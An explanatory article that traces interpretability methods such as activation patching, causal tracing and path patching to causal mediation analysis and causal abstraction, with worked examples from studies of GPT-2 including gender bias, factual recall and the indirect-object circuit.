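# Activation patching and causal scrubbing as rediscoveries of causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction

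## Background: two research communities and the network as a causal model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. In activation patching, one of their standard experiments, they run a network on one input, replace an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another input, and measure how much the output changes. Causal scrubbing, which the non-profit Redwood Research published in 2022, uses the same kind of replacement to test a whole explanation of some behaviour.

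Both methods have older counterparts outside the field. Epidemiologists and statisticians use causal mediation analysis to find out how much of a cause's effect runs through an intermediate variable, such as how much of a drug's benefit comes from lower blood pressure. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of interpretability research, traces the field's measures of direct and indirect effect to papers from 1992 and 2001. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. By 2021 academic groups had applied both mediation analysis and causal abstraction to neural networks. Whether the newer methods are rediscoveries of the older ones depends on technical details, on whether their developers had read the earlier work, and on what counts as a rediscovery.

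### Activations, layers and attention heads

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, which produce numbers called activations. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. The methods discussed here all change activations and leave the weights as they are.

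Most large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. A layer has two parts. One is a small network, called an MLP, that works on each position separately. The other is an attention block, which moves information between positions and consists of several attention heads working side by side. A head calculates how much weight to give each earlier position and brings in a weighted mixture of the information stored there. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study from Google DeepMind, write a layer like this:

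$$z^l_t = z^{l-1}_t + a^l_t + m^l_t$$

Here $z^l_t$ is the vector of running totals at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a^l_t$ is what the attention block adds to it, and $m^l_t$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts these totals into a score for every possible next token. Because each part adds its own contribution, a researcher can remove or replace one and let the rest of the calculation continue.

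### Why a network is already a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables and the rules that determine their values. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has a rule that gives its value from the values of other variables. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its rule with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. The usual notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is $do(Z = z')$.

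In an example from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), $X$ is a digit from 0 to 9, and $Y$ is true when $X$ is greater than 5. Someone who observes that $Y$ is true can conclude that $X$ is at least 6, but someone who sets $Y$ to true can conclude nothing about $X$, because the intervention cuts the link between them. A causal model describes both cases, while a table of correlations describes only observation.

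A neural network fits this definition without any adjustment:

| Causal model | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Exogenous variable | The input |
| Endogenous variables | The activations and the output |
| Rules | The functions that the layers compute, with their weights |
| Causal graph | The computational graph, i.e. which calculation feeds which |
| Intervention | Overwriting an activation during a run |

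Information in a network of this kind flows only from input to output, so no variable depends on itself. The network is also deterministic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states formally that fixing the input and the intervention fixes all the activations and the output, and that randomness enters only through the choice of inputs. A computational graph without loops is therefore the same thing as a deterministic causal model without loops. McGrath and colleagues conclude that intervening on a network is identical to intervening in a causal model. In both cases, one sets the chosen variables and then carries the calculation forward.

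A second example from Geiger and colleagues is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has two inputs, three neurons and one output:

$$Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 - X_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_2 - X_1), \quad Y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 + X_2)$$

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$$

On the input (3, 5), the neurons take the values 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. Setting $Y_2$ to zero lowers the output to 4, so $Y_2$ matters on this input. Setting $Y_1$ to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. On the input (5, 3), however, $Y_1$ matters and $Y_2$ does not, so the result of an intervention on one input may not hold on another.

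Copying a value from another run is just as easy. On the input (7, 1) the neurons are 6, 0 and 8. If we copy that 6 into $Y_1$ while the network runs on (3, 5), the output becomes 8, which is larger than any of the four input numbers. $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ can never both be positive in an ordinary run, so the intervention has put the network into a state that no input produces. Methods can differ in whether they count such states as a fair test of an explanation.

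Ablation means disabling part of a network to see how its behavior changes. Geiger and colleagues compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities a patient or animal loses when that region is damaged. The common methods they list are replacing activations with zeros, with an average over many inputs, or with values from a different input, and adding random noise. Each method overwrites or disturbs a variable, so each is an intervention, even if the researchers using it don't describe it in causal terms.

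Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest variables of a network with perfect precision, which they cannot do with weather, brains or economies. An epidemiologist, for example, cannot set a patient's blood pressure to an exact value, leave everything else in the body unchanged, and then rerun the same week with a different value. Much of causal inference deals with what researchers can still learn without such control, and under which assumptions.

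Exact interventions can still be hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter language model and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their first examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than in the intact model, partly making up for the loss. They call this the Hydra effect. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts at random during training and would have been an obvious explanation. A small drop in performance after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the ablated part was unused.

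The equivalence between networks and causal models concerns only the network's own workings. McGrath and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim that networks learn causal models of the world. The equivalence also does not explain the network by itself. Geiger and colleagues observe that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they have every weight and every function. They still lack a description short enough for a person to understand.

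That makes the choice of variables important, but the definition of a causal model leaves it open. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes the extreme case in which one hidden variable stands for the whole network, which makes the causal model correct but useless. Mueller and colleagues review more serious candidates, including single neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Researchers consider directions because interpretable features often do not line up with individual neurons. To intervene on a direction, a researcher must first find it, usually by training an additional tool, whereas neurons and heads need no such search.

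Academic researchers had described neural networks as causal models in print before causal scrubbing appeared. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats a layer as a variable in a causal model and uses one notation for neural networks and symbolic programs. By 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* introduced the same mapping as a standard framing.

### Two communities

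AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Many people who work on it met through LessWrong, a web forum whose team opened a second site, the AI Alignment Forum, for technical work in October 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented the new site as a hub for research and discussion that would also help newcomers get started. The two sites share a database, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the Forum.

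The founders chose this form deliberately. In the Forum's list of frequently asked questions, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, they argue that a well-designed forum, with immediate publication and readers' votes as a kind of peer review, now has more promise for encouraging collaboration than journals or conferences, though they grant that those might once have been the best way. Still, in 2021 only 50 to 100 people could post to the Forum without review.

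Redwood Research, which belongs to this community, published causal scrubbing on the Forum and has run training programmes for people early in their careers. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, often because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival, and most of their interpretability work appeared on blogs and forums until mid-2023. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" comes from Chris Olah, who used it in a series of online articles that researchers at OpenAI began in March 2020. Several of those researchers later moved to Anthropic and kept publishing in much the same way.

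The academics form a looser group. Those in language processing publish at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and, since 2018, at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural models of language. Specialists in causal inference work in statistics, epidemiology and computer science, and most of them were not particularly interested in neural networks when they developed their tools. The connection to philosophy is mainly through Stanford, where Thomas Icard, who helped to develop causal abstraction for neural networks, is a professor of philosophy and, by courtesy, of computer science (Stanford University, *Thomas Icard*). His interest in networks overlaps with an old problem in the philosophy of mind, which is what it takes for a physical system to carry out one computation rather than another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer an answer based on causal abstraction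 in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

Journals publish slowly. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received the long paper by Geiger and colleagues in January 2023 and published it in May 2025, whereas a forum post is public within minutes. Academics circulate preprints while they wait for journal publication, which provides certification by reviewers and a stable entry in citation indexes. Some alignment researchers want these too. *An Alignment Journal*, which announces a planned peer-reviewed journal, acknowledges that preprint servers and forums generally avoid the problems of existing venues but lack quality certification and institutional legitimacy.

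The two groups overlap. McGrath and colleagues, who work at a company, use both Pearl's notation and Redwood's way of choosing replacement values in one paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how their lead authors entered the field, because the methods alone often would not show which group a paper belongs to.

### What "rediscovery" can mean

People who call a method a rediscovery may mean any of four histories, and evidence that would establish one may be irrelevant to another.

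The word "rediscovery" most naturally suggests that someone devised a method without knowing it already existed. For this to be true, the two methods must be the same in substance, and the later inventors must not have known of the earlier one, directly or through colleagues. A missing citation is consistent with this but does not prove it. Better evidence would be a statement by the inventors about what they had read at the time, or a record of someone pointing out the earlier work to them after publication.

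In adaptation under a new name, researchers know the older method, change it to suit their problem and call it something else. They may cite it properly, but confusion arises later, when other people learn the method under its new name from tutorials and never check the references in the paper that adapted it. This is not rediscovery in the strict sense, although a newcomer who finds the older paper may well think it is.

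Authors can also know an earlier work and not cite it, perhaps because they were careless, thought the resemblance superficial, or wanted to look original. The missing citation looks the same as one caused by ignorance, so telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as acknowledgements, earlier papers by the same people, or dated comments under a post. The distinction matters for both blame and remedies, since a better literature search helps only people who did not know about the earlier work.

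Finally, two groups may converge on methods that share a central operation but use it differently. Both might overwrite activations with values from other inputs, for example, but disagree about which activations to overwrite, which inputs to draw on, or what result counts as a pass. The test is whether the two methods accept and reject the same explanations, which has to be settled with mathematics and worked examples rather than the researchers' biographies.

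Because a network's computational graph is equivalent to a causal model, anyone who can edit the network's activations and wants to know what a part of it does will sooner or later overwrite an activation and look at the output. Two groups could do this independently, so the shared operation is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other. Shared details that the problem does not require, such as a particular sampling scheme or measure of success, would be stronger evidence.

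A single label, such as "rediscovery," need not fit every case. A group may cite one precursor of its method and be unaware of another, and activation patching may have a different history from causal scrubbing.

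## Causal mediation analysis, from epidemiology to language models

Statisticians call the intermediate variable in a mediation analysis the mediator. The indirect effect is the part of an effect that runs through the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. For example, doctors whose patients already have their blood pressure under control would want to know how much stopping smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack other than by lowering blood pressure.

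### From regression coefficients to counterfactuals

Scientists asked such questions long before they had a formal theory. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) cites an example from Cochran (1957). Soil fumigants increase oat yields and reduce the eelworms that attack the crop, and researchers want to know whether the yields rise because there are fewer eelworms. Psychologists usually relied on a regression procedure from Baron and Kenny (1986), a paper with over 17,000 citations by 2010. The procedure assumes linear equations with one fixed coefficient for each causal link, so the direct effect is the same whatever value the mediator takes, and the indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along the path through the mediator.

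This fails when the exposure and the mediator interact, for example when a drug works only in patients who also take aspirin. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that statistical adjustment for the mediator, then the most common way of estimating a direct effect, can give biased results. Randomising the exposure does not solve the problem, even in a crossover trial, where each person spends time both with and without the exposure. If doctors can block the mediator, a trial that randomises both the exposure and the blocking can separate the direct and indirect effects, but only if the exposure and the mediator never interact.

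They also proposed a definition that does not assume linearity. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), their "pure direct effect" is the effect the exposure would have if the intermediate variable kept the value it would have had without the exposure. Pearl adopted this definition and renamed it the "natural" direct effect.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, contrasts the natural direct effect with a "controlled" direct effect, for which the researcher holds the mediator at one chosen value for everybody. His example is a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, and the drug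 does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher fixes the aspirin at a positive dose. A manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches needs the natural effect, since people would still take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts.

Indirect effects had been harder to define, because holding a variable constant cannot block the direct route while leaving the indirect one open. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. Any change in the patient's condition then comes from the aspirin.

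### The total, direct and indirect effect

Let $Y(x, m)$ be the outcome for one person when the cause has the value $x$ and the mediator the value $m$, and let $M(x)$ be the value that the mediator takes by itself when the cause is $x$. For a change of the cause from 0 to 1, the average effects in a population are:

$$\text{TE} = E[\,Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))\,]$$

$$\text{NDE} = E[\,Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))\,]$$

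$$\text{NIE} = E[\,Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))\,]$$

TE is the total effect. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect of changing the cause while the mediator keeps its old value, and the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of changing the mediator while the cause keeps its old value. The terms $Y(1, M(0))$ and $Y(0, M(1))$ are unusual counterfactuals because each combines a cause from one situation with a mediator value from another. For example, a person who takes a drug cannot also have the aspirin intake they would have had without it, unless the two intakes happen to be the same.

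Take the outcome $y = x + m + 2xm$, with a mediator that simply copies the cause, $m = x$. There are four combinations:

| | $m = 0$ | $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x = 1$ | 1 | 4 |

When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so does $m$, and $y$ rises from 0 to 4, so the total effect is 4. Changing $x$ alone gives a direct effect of 1, and changing $m$ alone gives an indirect effect of 1. The remaining 2 comes from the term $2xm$, which neither effect includes because it is zero unless both variables are 1. Without that term, the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total effect, as they always do in a linear model.

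If we measure the indirect effect with the cause already at 1, as $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))$, it includes the interaction and comes to 4 − 1 = 3. Robins called this the total indirect effect, and the version with the cause at 0 the pure indirect effect. Imai and colleagues show that the total effect equals the indirect effect under one condition plus the direct effect under the other. Here that gives 3 + 1, or 1 + 3 if the direct effect is measured with the mediator at $M(1)$. A researcher could therefore correctly report that either a quarter or three quarters of the effect runs through the mediator, so the reported share means little unless the researcher also states which version it is.

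Pearl extended the idea from single mediators to chosen sets of paths. Links on a chosen path carry the sender's new value, and all other links carry the value the sender would have had under the old cause. He called the result a path-specific effect. This method switches off particular connections but leaves the variables themselves free to change.

### Estimating the effects in people

Randomising the cause in a trial is enough to estimate the total effect, because the untreated group shows what would have happened on average to the treated group without treatment. But neither group shows the average of $Y(1, M(0))$. Imai and colleagues prove that average direct and indirect effects can be identified from ordinary data under an assumption they call sequential ignorability, which has two parts. Among people with the same background characteristics, treatment must be as good as random. Among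 people who also received the same treatment, the mediator's value must be as good as random.

Randomisation guarantees only the part of the assumption that concerns treatment. In one example from Imai and colleagues, 136 students watched a television report about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which was presented as a matter of free speech to 67 of them and as a threat to public order to the other 69. The researchers suspected that the framing changed the students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they cared about public order. They could assign the reports at random but not the students' attitudes. Conservative students might worry more about public order and, in some cases, also have more sympathy for the Klan, which would make attitude and tolerance related even if neither caused the other. No experiment of this type can test the assumption directly, so Imai and colleagues recommend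 calculating how much the results would change if it were false.

The problem is worse when the treatment itself affects something that influences both mediator and outcome, because it is wrong either to adjust for that variable or to ignore it. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* handles such a case in a leukaemia study by replacing the natural effects with "interventional" ones, in which each person gets a mediator value drawn at random from those seen in similar people. Another option is to assume no interaction. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* gives Robins and Greenland's version of this assumption, in which $Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)$ must be the same for every $m$. In the example above that difference is $1 + 2m$, so the assumption fails. Some statisticians object to natural effects altogether, because these effects depend on independence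 between quantities that can never occur together. Naimi (2014) reviews that dispute for epidemiologists.

None of this applies to a neural network, because researchers can repeat a run exactly and set any activation in it. They can compute $Y(1, M(0))$ by recording the mediator's value in one run and inserting it in another. Other neurons may influence both the mediator and the output, as a confounder would, but overwriting the mediator removes their influence on it. An inserted value also has the same effect as one the network computed itself, because the later layers receive only the number. Researchers still have to choose which inputs to compare, which parts to treat as mediators and how to measure the output. Interactions no longer prevent them from calculating the effects, but can still keep the direct and indirect effects from adding up to the total effect.

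### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They were dissatisfied with probing, which trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In their adaptation, a sentence takes the place of the patient, an edit to the sentence is the treatment, a neuron or attention head is the mediator, and the model's bias is the outcome.

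Their main subject was GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, in five sizes from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. For the neuron experiments they put 169 professions into 17 templates such as "The nurse said that", which made 2,873 sentences, the Professions dataset. They measured bias by a ratio of probabilities for the next word:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical word} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical word} \mid u)}$$

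In an example from Vig and colleagues, the model follows "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. An unbiased model would have a ratio of 1. The text intervention replaces the profession with a word for the gender opposite to its stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". After "The man said that", "he" has a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined each effect as a proportional change because the ratios vary widely between sentences. The total effect for this sentence is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

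For the indirect effect of a neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron, at the position of that word, to the value it has when the word is "man". For the direct effect they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. Written out, the indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = E_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\, z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

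where "null" means that the text stays as it is and $z$ is the mediator. This is Pearl's definition on a proportional scale, and it is also what interpretability researchers now call activation patching. Geiger, in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides, presents the experiment under that name.

The attention experiments used sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two existing tests for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model chooses between "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Here the edit changes "she" to "he", and the mediators are a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words.

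The total effects were:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Professions | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 117 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 distil | 82 | 130.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 112.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 115.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 96.86 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1,558 | 225.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The untrained network, with random weights, shows almost no effect, so the bias comes from training. On Winobias and Winogender, the effect mostly grows with model size. The figures for these two datasets exclude sentences where the edit had a negative effect, and then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest effects. On all 160 Winobias sentences, the effect for GPT-2 small is 0.115, less than half the figure in the table, although larger models still tend to have larger effects. The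 Professions averages also combine very different effects for different stereotypes. In GPT-2 small, the effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

### Where the effect sits

Changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads was enough to match the indirect effect of changing all 144 together. The first six that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. The untrained network had no such pattern. One head in layer 5 attended to the stereotypical candidate (the nurse, when the pronoun was "she"), another to the words just after it, and a head in layer 4 to the other candidate. Earlier work had linked the first of these heads to pronouns by looking at its attention patterns. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the total for all heads is what remains after opposing contributions partly cancel.

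About 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small together matched the effect of all its neurons, and 57% of those were in the word embeddings, which turn words into numbers, or in the next layer. The joint effect of the neurons was much larger than the sum of their individual effects, which was not true of the heads. For heads, the sum of the individual indirect effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. For neurons, the individual effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. In the largest model, they added up to 2.9, while the joint effect was 225.2.

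Vig and colleagues take this to mean that neurons reinforce one another, but part of the gap could come from using a ratio. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons raised the ratio by 0.4%, independently of the rest. Their separate effects would add up to a 400% increase, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 54. On a log scale, these neurons would not interact at all. Vig and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with three other measures and found similar patterns overall, though in absolute terms the effects were less concentrated in a few parts of the model.

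They were surprised that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to nearly the total effect, since the network is far from linear. They explained this with a condition that must hold for each sentence, namely that changing the mediator makes the same difference whether or not the text has changed. The example with $y = x + m + 2xm$ violates it, because changing $m$ adds 1 when $x$ is 0 and 3 when $x$ is 1. They compared the two sides of the condition for every head and every Winobias sentence, and a straight-line fit had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.78. The condition held well on average and less well for individual cases. For the heads taken together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model size except the smallest, so most of the gender effect on Winobias went through attention.

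Some findings carried over to other models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text word by word, again had a few influential heads and effects that nearly added up. The results were mixed for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words. There is no obvious way to score a continuation of several words with these models, and in the large version of BERT the effect was limited to a few heads under one scoring method but not under another. In GPT-2's neurons, the effect is largest at the embeddings and then drops quickly. None of the five additional models in the neuron experiments shared this pattern, and the authors had no convincing explanation.

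They also replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four models from distil to large. In GPT-2 medium, the effects were spread over all layers instead of clustering in the early ones. They conclude that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference, though "they" could also have been plural in these sentences.

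The NeurIPS version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, covers the GPT-2 experiments and focuses on which heads and neurons mediate the effect. Both versions cite Robins and Greenland as well as Pearl. Both also suggest path-specific effects as a next step, because an indirect effect shows that a head matters but not which later parts of the network use its output.

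## Activation patching and the effect it measures

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, but their procedure works for any behaviour that differs between two prompts. The network runs on a base input, and a source input supplies the activation that the researcher inserts into that run. Activation patching usually takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the source input and store its activations.
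2. Run it on the base input and record the output.
3. Run it on the base input again, overwrite one activation with the stored one, let the later layers calculate with the new value, and record the output.

The patching effect is the output of the third run minus the output of the second. *PatchLens* (2026) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source input and "The Colosseum is in" as the base input. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris" in the third run, the inserted activation carried information that distinguishes the two buildings. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer, word position or attention head and plot the effects as a map of the network.

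With $b$ for the base input and $s$ for the source input, and otherwise the notation of the mediation formulas, the patching effect is

$$Y(b, M(s)) - Y(b, M(b))$$

This is the natural indirect effect of changing the input from $b$ to $s$, averaged over many pairs of prompts instead of over patients. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, also identify the result of replacing a component's activation as the natural indirect effect.

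Interpretability researchers sometimes call the indirect effect of the input through a component a total effect, which can confuse readers who know the mediation literature. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a component inside the network as the cause. If component A affects component B both directly and through a third component C, replacing A's activation everywhere measures A's total effect on B. When B is the output, this number is also the indirect effect of the input through A.

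### Why the two directions disagree

Most experiments pair a clean input, on which the model gives the answer of interest, with a corrupted input, on which it does not. Inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising, and inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising. The two effects need not be equal in size and opposite in sign.

They do not in the earlier example, where $y = x + m + 2xm$ and the mediator copies the cause. Let $x = 1$ be the clean input and $x = 0$ the corrupted one:

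| Direction | Run | Inserted mediator | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | $x = 0$ | $m = 1$ | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Noising | $x = 1$ | $m = 0$ | 4 | 1 | −3 |

In the denoising run, $x$ stays at 0, so the joint term $2xm$ is also 0 and restoring the mediator adds only its own contribution of 1. In the noising run, $x$ is 1, so removing the mediator takes away both that contribution and the 2 from the joint term. Without the joint term, the two changes would be +1 and −1.

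Both numbers are natural indirect effects. Denoising measures the indirect effect of changing $x$ from 0 to 1, and noising measures the indirect effect of changing it from 1 to 0. The total effects of these changes, +4 and −4, differ only in sign, but the indirect effects also differ in size because each holds the cause at its own starting value. The 3 is Robins's total indirect effect.

Noising and denoising can disagree, and either one alone can miss important parts of a network. Suppose a model needs two attention heads to produce an answer. Noising either head in the clean run destroys the answer, but denoising only one in the corrupted run has no effect. If either head is enough by itself, noising one has no effect, while denoising one restores the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda described these cases in 2024 as AND and OR structures. An unchanged output is therefore weaker evidence than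 *PatchLens* suggests when it concludes that the relevant information must be elsewhere, because the activation may carry the information but need another component that the base run does not supply.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". In their method, causal tracing, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name instead of replacing the prompt with another. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings, so the model will probably get the answer wrong. Then they run the model with the same noise again but restore one hidden state (the running total at one word position after one layer) to its clean value. The resulting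 rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the indirect effect of that state. This is denoising, with the noisy prompt as the base input.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring only the contribution of one MLP at that position had an effect that peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Effects were also strong in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

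A restored state can affect the output by many routes, so Meng et al. (2022) ran a second experiment to test whether the MLPs mattered. They restored a state but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values, so the restoration could act only through routes that bypassed those MLPs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such transition. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and then changed individual facts by editing the weights of one such MLP.

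Causal tracing measures the indirect effect as mediation analysis defines it. Meng and colleagues cite Pearl's definitions and calculate this effect for each state, but they leave out the direct effect, which they found noisy and uninformative. They added a way to corrupt any prompt without writing a matching one, and a map of effects over every layer and word position. Their experiment blocking the MLPs was an early use in language models of path-specific effects, which Vig and colleagues had suggested as a next step.

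### Path patching

Blocking a set of components shows whether an effect passes through them, but not which component passes information to which. Path patching changes the value that one component sends to another and leaves its other connections unchanged. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

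To measure how one head, the sender, affects a later component, the receiver, they use four runs:

1. Run the model on the source sentence and store the activations.
2. Run it on the base sentence and store the activations.
3. Run it on the base sentence with the sender's activation from the source sentence. Hold every other head at its base value, let the MLPs recalculate, and record what the receiver now gets.
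4. Run it on the base sentence once more, insert only the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recalculate.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every path from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. In mediation terms, the sender is the cause, the receiver is the outcome, and the other heads are mediators. Because the mediators keep their old values, the run measures a natural direct effect. The sender can still affect the receiver through MLPs, so "direct" means only that no other attention head lies between them.

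The source sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three Name Mover Heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head number, both counted from 0), attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the names they attend to. Further back, four S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name, and earlier heads detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

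To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But when they removed the three Name Mover Heads from the whole model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. The circuit was still incomplete, because an automated search found groups of heads whose removal affected the logit difference differently in the circuit and the full model, by up to 3.09.

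Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood Research, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths between input and output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to what it receives:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. They give each occurrence its own copy, a rewriting they call treeification:

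$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting $x_3$ to the source input and leaving the other copies at the base input changes only the path through both layers. For example, let $f_0$ double its input and $f_1$ square it, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 0. The unpatched output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing $x_3$ alone lowers it by 8, to 4, and changing $x_2$ alone lowers it by 5, to 7, but changing both lowers it by only 9. The effects of single paths need not add up to their joint effect, just as direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect.

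Their result is Pearl's path-specific effect in deterministic form. In a population, some path-specific effects cannot be estimated even from perfect experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that this happens when a variable lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator, because that variable would have to take two values at once. In a network, a researcher can compute the effect with two copies of the variable.

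In the gender experiments, Vig and colleagues patched a component they thought might matter and looked for a change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead use path patching on every path that should not matter if an explanation is correct, and they expect no change. The average change over pairs of inputs is the unexplained effect. They divide it by the average total effect and subtract the result from 100% to get the share of the behaviour that the explanation accounts for.

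They tried this on induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text completes a later "N" with "athan". In the standard explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. In a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the share to 48.6%, and allowing the heads to match up to three tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. They looked at the tokens with large remaining errors and found that one induction head also made any earlier token more likely to recur, whatever came before it. Adding the paths for this raised the share to 73.5%.

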